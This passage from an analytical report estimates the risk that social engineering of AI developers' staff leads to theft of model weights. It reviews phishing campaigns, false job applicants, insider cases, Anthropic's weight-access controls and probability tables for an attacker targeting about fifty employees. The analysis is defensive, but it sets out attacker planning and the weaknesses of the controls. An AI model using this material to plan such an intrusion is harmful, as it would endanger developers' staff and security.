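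The targets worked at think tanks, universities and law firms, not at AI developers, and Proofpoint believes the group wanted to learn how the US makes policy rather than steal technology. The campaign still matters to AI developers because their staff correspond with policy experts. An attacker who took over an expert's account could continue a real conversation from the expert's own address, so checking the sender's address would not reveal the attack.

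Criminals also use the names of AI developers in mass phishing, which has even less to do with the developers' staff. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes emails that imitated account notices from Anthropic. The emails, sent over three days in April 2026, warned people at more than 2,000 organisations that they had broken the rules for using Claude.

### Applicants with false identities

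In a stock-market filing before it listed its shares in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

Anthropic states in the filing that false applicants have already appeared. This is more informative than a warning that they might, because companies use such filings to warn investors about almost anything that could go wrong, as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) illustrates. Anthropic doesn't say in the quoted passage how many false applicants there were, whether it hired any of them or what they wanted. Some may have been spies, and others may have wanted a well-paid job that they couldn't get under their own name.

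A false job application is pretexting aimed at recruiters and interviewers. If it succeeds, the company gives the impostor a laptop, a login and a hardware key, so phishing-resistant login offers no protection. The attacker can also try many times. If each of 20 false applicants had a 5% chance of being hired, and the outcomes were independent, the company would have a 64% chance of hiring at least one. The 20 and the 5% are invented, and nobody has published real figures.

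This route is slow, though, because the impostor has to pass technical interviews, do the job well enough to keep it and wait for access to anything valuable. A company can also check identity documents in person before issuing equipment, which should stop applicants who can't safely appear under the name they gave. This check would do less against someone with good forged papers or someone who applies under their own name on behalf of a foreign state.

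Constantin adds that the filing warns of state-backed actors and competitors who might pressure employees after they join. That is coercion rather than deception, because an employee who gives in knows what they are doing.

### Vetting, turnstiles and former intelligence officers

The Financial Times reported in November 2026 on how three developers protect themselves against state espionage. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Its private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs watching its own staff, and it told the newspaper that it has strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents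 need approval to visit.

These accounts come from the companies and from people familiar with their plans, and they include no results. Most of the measures target insiders and visitors. A closed building would make it hard for a stranger to walk up to an employee and ask for their keys, as the researchers did at Twente, but it wouldn't stop an email or a phone call. Monitoring staff may also help against social engineering, because an attacker who uses a deceived employee's login may open files that the employee never needed, and a system designed to detect dishonest staff could flag this.

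### Break-ins and insiders

Some of the best-known security incidents at AI developers don't belong in this record. CBS News reported in September 2026 (*3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*) that three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model. The contractors who reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview exploited a technical flaw. Unless the intruders also deceived somebody, these cases are evidence about the companies' software, and staff training would not have prevented them.

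Cases in which an employee is accused of wrongdoing also need to be kept separate from cases in which an employee believed a false story. In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room, according to SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). OpenAI dismissed him.

Some former employees weren't surprised by the discovery. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices since before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Lax security habits may well make a company easier to deceive, but these complaints don't establish how often its staff would fall for a deceptive phone call.

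A single attack can fall into more than one category. SweetSpecter's emails carried malware, but they count as social engineering because the malware would have worked only if somebody had opened the attachment. An impostor who got a job and then planted a microphone would belong in both the deception and the insider counts.

### Why the record gives no rate

| Attempt | People approached | People deceived |
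|---|---|---|
| Emails to OpenAI staff, 2024 | Fewer than 10 (Proofpoint) | None reported; no separate result for personal accounts (OpenAI) |
| Texts to Mixpanel staff, 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, probably at least one |
| TA419 emails to policy experts, 2026 | Fewer than 10 (Stan) | Not disclosed (Otto) |
| False applicants at Anthropic | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

None of these cases supplies both the number of people approached and the number deceived, as Cloudflare's account of the 2022 texts did.

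Filling in the missing cells wouldn't give a reliable success rate, because the cases that become public aren't a fair sample of all attempts. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on a company's staff and 20 succeed, a rate of 2%. The apparent rate would be 0% if ten failures and no successes became public, and 50% if five of each did.

Companies have more reason to publish some cases than others. OpenAI described SweetSpecter in a report on malicious accounts it had banned, and the story reflected well on its defences. A company has much less reason to disclose that an engineer gave a password to a stranger if no customer was affected. When attackers steal customers' data, as they did from Mixpanel, the company often has to tell the people affected, so such thefts are more likely to become public than thefts of research secrets, which might never be disclosed.

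Attempts that nobody notices go unreported. OpenAI's filter had blocked the 2024 emails, but the company learned what they were from an outsider. Without that tip, it might never have distinguished them from the many other messages it blocked. Even a successful deception can go unnoticed if the attacker only reads and copies information.

Much of the public record also depends on who was looking for attacks. Proofpoint, which sells email security, found or helped to document both email campaigns. Email filters don't detect phone calls, so the absence of calls from these cases is poor evidence that nobody makes them. Cloudflare's staff reported calls from people posing as its IT department in 2021, and staff at an AI developer may well get similar ones.

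Finally, attempts can take months to become public. OpenAI described the May 2024 emails in October, and the February 2026 email became public more than seven months after TA419 sent it. The record for late 2026 is therefore probably incomplete. A year may also have more known cases only because more people reported them.

### Requests that look like work

The cases are more useful as a guide to pretexts. Attackers asked for help with a product, for an expert's opinion and for a job. Each request fits the recipient's normal work. Support staff have to read messages from unknown users, recruiters have to open CVs from strangers, and policy experts often get invitations to comment. Telling them to be wary of unexpected messages helps little because answering such messages is part of their job.

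Many of the usual test emails instead imitate password notices and account warnings, which were the least successful lures in the San Diego trial. An AI developer that tested its staff only with those could get a low click rate and learn very little about the attacks its staff actually face. A better test would start with a plausible request and no link, and count how many people replied and how many then followed a link sent later. None of the trials described above did this.

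Having support staff and recruiters open strangers' files only in an isolated system may help more than asking them to be suspicious, because they can then do their jobs without judging who is honest. This wouldn't have helped the policy experts, who were asked to sign in rather than open a file, but a hardware security key would have, because it wouldn't have worked on the fake page.

Personal accounts are harder to protect because the employer's filter doesn't check their messages, and its security team can't remove copies from other people's inboxes after the first report. SweetSpecter sent messages to personal accounts in 2024, and the attackers who texted Cloudflare's staff in 2022 used both personal and work phone numbers. How much an attacker gains from a personal computer depends largely on whether the employee can also log in to work from it. Employers can ask staff to report suspicious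 messages sent to their personal accounts, but will hear only about those that staff recognise.

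## An estimate for staff with access to model weights

An estimate for staff with access to an AI developer's model weights has to rely on rates from other workplaces. Suppose an attacker approaches 50 of these staff once each, 10% are deceived, and 5% of the successful deceptions give the attacker usable access. The chance of at least one success is then about 22%. The 10% comes from a field experiment, but the 5% is an assumption.

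### Do the measured rates carry over?

Technical knowledge probably protects an AI developer's staff less than one might expect. In the Maryland experiment, it helped much less against a good lure than against a weak one. Lain and colleagues also warn that the link between technical knowledge and susceptibility isn't simple, because heavy users of one specialised program at the Swiss company often failed.

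*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested AI-written internal emails on about 9,000 people at a university. Click rates varied only modestly by department, from 8.5% to 13.3%, and faculty and research staff engaged with the emails more than people in other roles. In a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Maroni (2026) found that personalised AI-written emails got substantially more clicks than a generic one, even among technically aware people.

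The rate may also be lower because many AI researchers have long public records, and in the Braunschweig experiment staff with the longest AI-written profiles clicked on only 6.3% of the AI's emails. But a better model might remove that advantage, and some people with access to weights may be infrastructure engineers who have published little.

Strong login lowers the conversion rate, so counting it as a reason for a lower susceptibility rate as well would count it twice.

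Field evidence suggests that effort raises the rate. At Braunschweig, a person who spent seven minutes on each email got clicks from 24% of recipients, compared with 10% for the automated system. At that pace, writing to 50 people would take less than six hours. Accuracy seems to matter too. In the *Engineered Persuasion* survey, people found messages more credible when the details fitted their role, and more suspicious when the details were wrong or vague. An attacker with time to check details should therefore do better, although the survey recorded only what people said they would do.

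No experiment has tested an attacker who spends weeks on one person. Czybik and colleagues cite the security firm Barracuda Networks as reporting that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. This suggests that targeting helps attackers, but it doesn't measure how people respond, because filters stop much mass phishing and attackers choose spear-phishing targets for their access.

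Work that invites contact from strangers probably raises the rate too, though nobody has measured by how much. The known attempts on AI developers' staff exploited this feature of their work.

On this evidence, 10% is a reasonable middle estimate for one personalised email. The rate could be 6% if the Braunschweig result for people with long profiles also holds for these staff, or 25% if the attacker writes well.

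### What one deceived employee can reach

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights argued that adequate protection would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". It identified about 40 ways to attack the weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Anthropic has since published a fairly detailed account of its controls, which other developers may or may not match.

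Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the ASL-3 security standard, which the company adopted in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Under the standard, an employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Because of the approval rule, an attacker who takes over one account still needs another person to approve the request.

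How much requiring approval helps depends on how carefully the approvers check. If an attacker had to deceive two people separately, each with a 10% chance of being fooled, the chance of fooling both would be 1%. But the approver sees a request from a real colleague's account. If approvers accepted half of such requests, the chance would be 5%, so the control would only halve the risk. As with the IRS managers, approval protects much better if the approver checks with the colleague before agreeing.

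Several of the ten controls in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 limit what an attacker can do with a stolen login. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights, and staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, so a stolen login should be useless on the attacker's own computer. The attacker would need to control an employee's machine. Those machines run only pre-approved software, a restriction that would probably have blocked the program the Twente callers asked people to run.

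The size of the weights also helps the defender. Anthropic describes its weights as multi-terabyte and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, but it doesn't publish the limits. For example, copying two terabytes would take a little over two days at 10 megabytes per second and 23 days at one megabyte per second, which would give a security team time to notice. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected them to make undetected theft very difficult only "over time".

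These limits do little to protect research know-how, which can leak in a short document or a phone call. The conversion rate for know-how must be higher than the one for weights, and this estimate doesn't cover it.

### Which controls are in force now

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the detailed 2025 standard with a plan to maintain or improve the same protections. It had come to consider the standard's lists of required controls too rigid. The change came in version 3.0 of its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and Anthropic introduced version 3.4 on 8 July. In its safety roadmap, updated on 19 October, Anthropic still promises protections at least as rigorous as the existing ones, but says it can't assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

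The company's August risk report lists the same ten controls, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's analysis. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of them and didn't say which six. It has good reasons not to tell attackers where the gaps are, but outsiders therefore can't know whether, for example, some staff are exempt from second-person approval.

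Anthropic has tightened access to its weights, though more slowly than planned. In October 2024 it intended to remove persistent, high-privilege access to them. It began a company-wide security drive in April 2026, and in August it reported that it had reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Such access leaves an attacker with fewer steps to complete, even though it doesn't include permission to copy the weights. The company also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

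Isolated networks would go further. In May 2026 the company doubted they were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

The controls are designed to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically target the company. An attacker who researches 50 employees one by one could easily be such a programme. According to rud.is, Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet stop these attackers, and that theft becomes more attractive as developers close off other ways to extract a model's abilities. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to the fourth of RAND's five levels once models become more dangerous, but Anthropic doesn't commit to reaching that level alone.

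### The dispute over the 2025 standard

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025) that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Habryka reasoned that a team at one of these companies, with a senior executive's backing, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights. He estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year.

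Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied the standard to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. His colleague Holden Karnofsky said the scenario was outside the policy, because a change on 14 May 2025 had excluded "sophisticated insiders". The policy defined these as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Habryka objected that hardly anyone would read "insider" as including another company's staff. Karnofsky wasn't persuaded, but said he would push for clearer wording.

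The exchange didn't settle whether a cloud company's staff could have taken the weights. Habryka inferred the conditions in the data centres from public information, and Clinton said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Karnofsky's main argument was about what the policy covered, so it would hold even if such a theft were easy.

The policy excludes sophisticated insiders, including engineers with access to the weights, but it covers an outside criminal who tricks one of those engineers. Either attacker would have an engineer's access, so controls that can't stop a dishonest engineer may not stop someone who has taken over an honest engineer's computer.

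### Fifty people, one attempt each

Habryka and the people he asked had understood the excluded group to be 50 to 100 people. Habryka thought Karnofsky's reading would make it 2,000 to 3,000, though Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. An attacker could therefore plausibly approach 50 of the staff closest to the weights.

If the susceptibility rate p is 10% and the conversion rate c is 5%, each approach has a 0.5% chance of giving access. The chance that all fifty fail is 0.995^50, or 78%.

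| Case | p | c | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any deception, at the rate for routine tests | 1.4% | not applied | 51% |
| Any deception, personalised email | 10% | not applied | 99% |
| Usable access | 10% | 5% (assumed) | 22% |
| Usable access, after training | 8.3% | 5% (assumed) | 19% |
| Usable access, with conversion halved | 10% | 2.5% (assumed) | 12% |

Even at the lowest published rate, the attacker has about a 50% chance of deceiving at least one person. A developer whose security depends on nobody ever being deceived will probably have a breach.

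Usable access here means the attacker can act as the employee on a system that leads to the weights. The attacker still has to copy them. If one in ten such cases ended in theft, the 22% estimate would fall to about 2.5%, but nobody has measured that share either.

The training row subtracts the full 1.7 percentage points found in the San Diego trial. This is a generous estimate of training's effect, because the click rate in the trial's control group was higher than the 10% used here. Reducing the 10% by the same proportion as in the trial would make the table's final figure about 20%.

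Only the product of p and c matters, so cutting the conversion rate by 17% would help as much as the training. The conversion rate is the better target because a company can probably cut it by much more than that. Google knew of no account takeovers after it required security keys, while no training in the large randomised trials came close to eliminating clicks.

### Other values for the inputs

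| Susceptibility rate | c = 0.1% | c = 1% | c = 5% | c = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (routine tests) | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% | 13% |
| 10% (automated personalised email) | 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 64% |
| 25% (well-written personalised email) | 1% | 12% | 47% | 92% |
| 50% (live caller) | 2% | 22% | 72% | 99% |

The live-caller row uses a round number within the IRS range. Changing a password or running a program for a caller helps the attacker more than opening a link does, so the right conversion rate for calls is probably higher.

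A larger group with less access can pose the same risk. If an attacker approached 2,500 people whose conversion rate was 0.1%, a fiftieth of the assumed 5%, the chance of success would again be 22%. A campaign that size would be harder to hide, but protecting only the fifty people closest to the weights probably isn't enough.

If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success rises quickly with repetition. At p = 10% and c = 5%, it is 63% after four rounds of fifty approaches and 95% after twelve monthly rounds.

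However, conversions are unlikely to be independent, because a login system that blocks one stolen password will usually block the next. Suppose the 5% is instead the chance that the company's defences have a flaw that an attacker could exploit through any deceived employee. An attacker who approaches fifty people will almost certainly deceive at least one, so the chance of access is about 5%, and it stays there after twelve rounds. Training hardly changes this risk, because somebody will still fall for the attack, but halving the chance of a flaw halves it.

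The truth is probably in between. In May 2025 Anthropic was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some accounts or systems were presumably less protected than others. Each new attempt gives an attacker another chance to find a less protected one.

Early reporting helps most against an attacker who works slowly. If the attacker writes to the fifty people one at a time and a single report ends the campaign, the 22% chance falls to about 8% with the 5.6% reporting rate from Hydari's university, and to about 2% with the Swiss office workers' 22% reporting rate. If the attacker sends all the emails at once, reports can protect only people who haven't yet responded. Protecting half of the fifty would reduce the chance to 12%, as would halving the conversion rate.

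These benefits depend on the security team using one report to find the other emails, which is difficult if each has a different sender and story. People may also report convincing lures less often. In the *Engineered Persuasion* survey, people who didn't intend to click were less likely to report a message, relative to deleting it, the more personalised it was.

### The least known input

Susceptibility rates vary widely, but the range is considerably narrower for a given lure, channel and level of effort. No one has measured the conversion rate at an AI developer, and Cloudflare's three stolen passwords are too few to estimate it from.

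The assumed 5% conversion rate from clicks to usable access may be too high for email. If people entered passwords about a quarter as often as they clicked, as at Hydari's university, one stolen password in five would have to give usable access. That seems high for a company that requires hardware keys everywhere. At a 1% conversion rate, the chance of at least one success among the fifty is only 5%. But 5% conversion may be too low for an attacker who gets around the keys through an app approval or the help desk.

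A developer could measure the rate by authorizing testers to deceive staff and recording how far each success gets them. Anthropic already uses simulated attacks to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't appear to have published a conversion rate from them. Even a rough figure would narrow the estimate more than another study of click rates.
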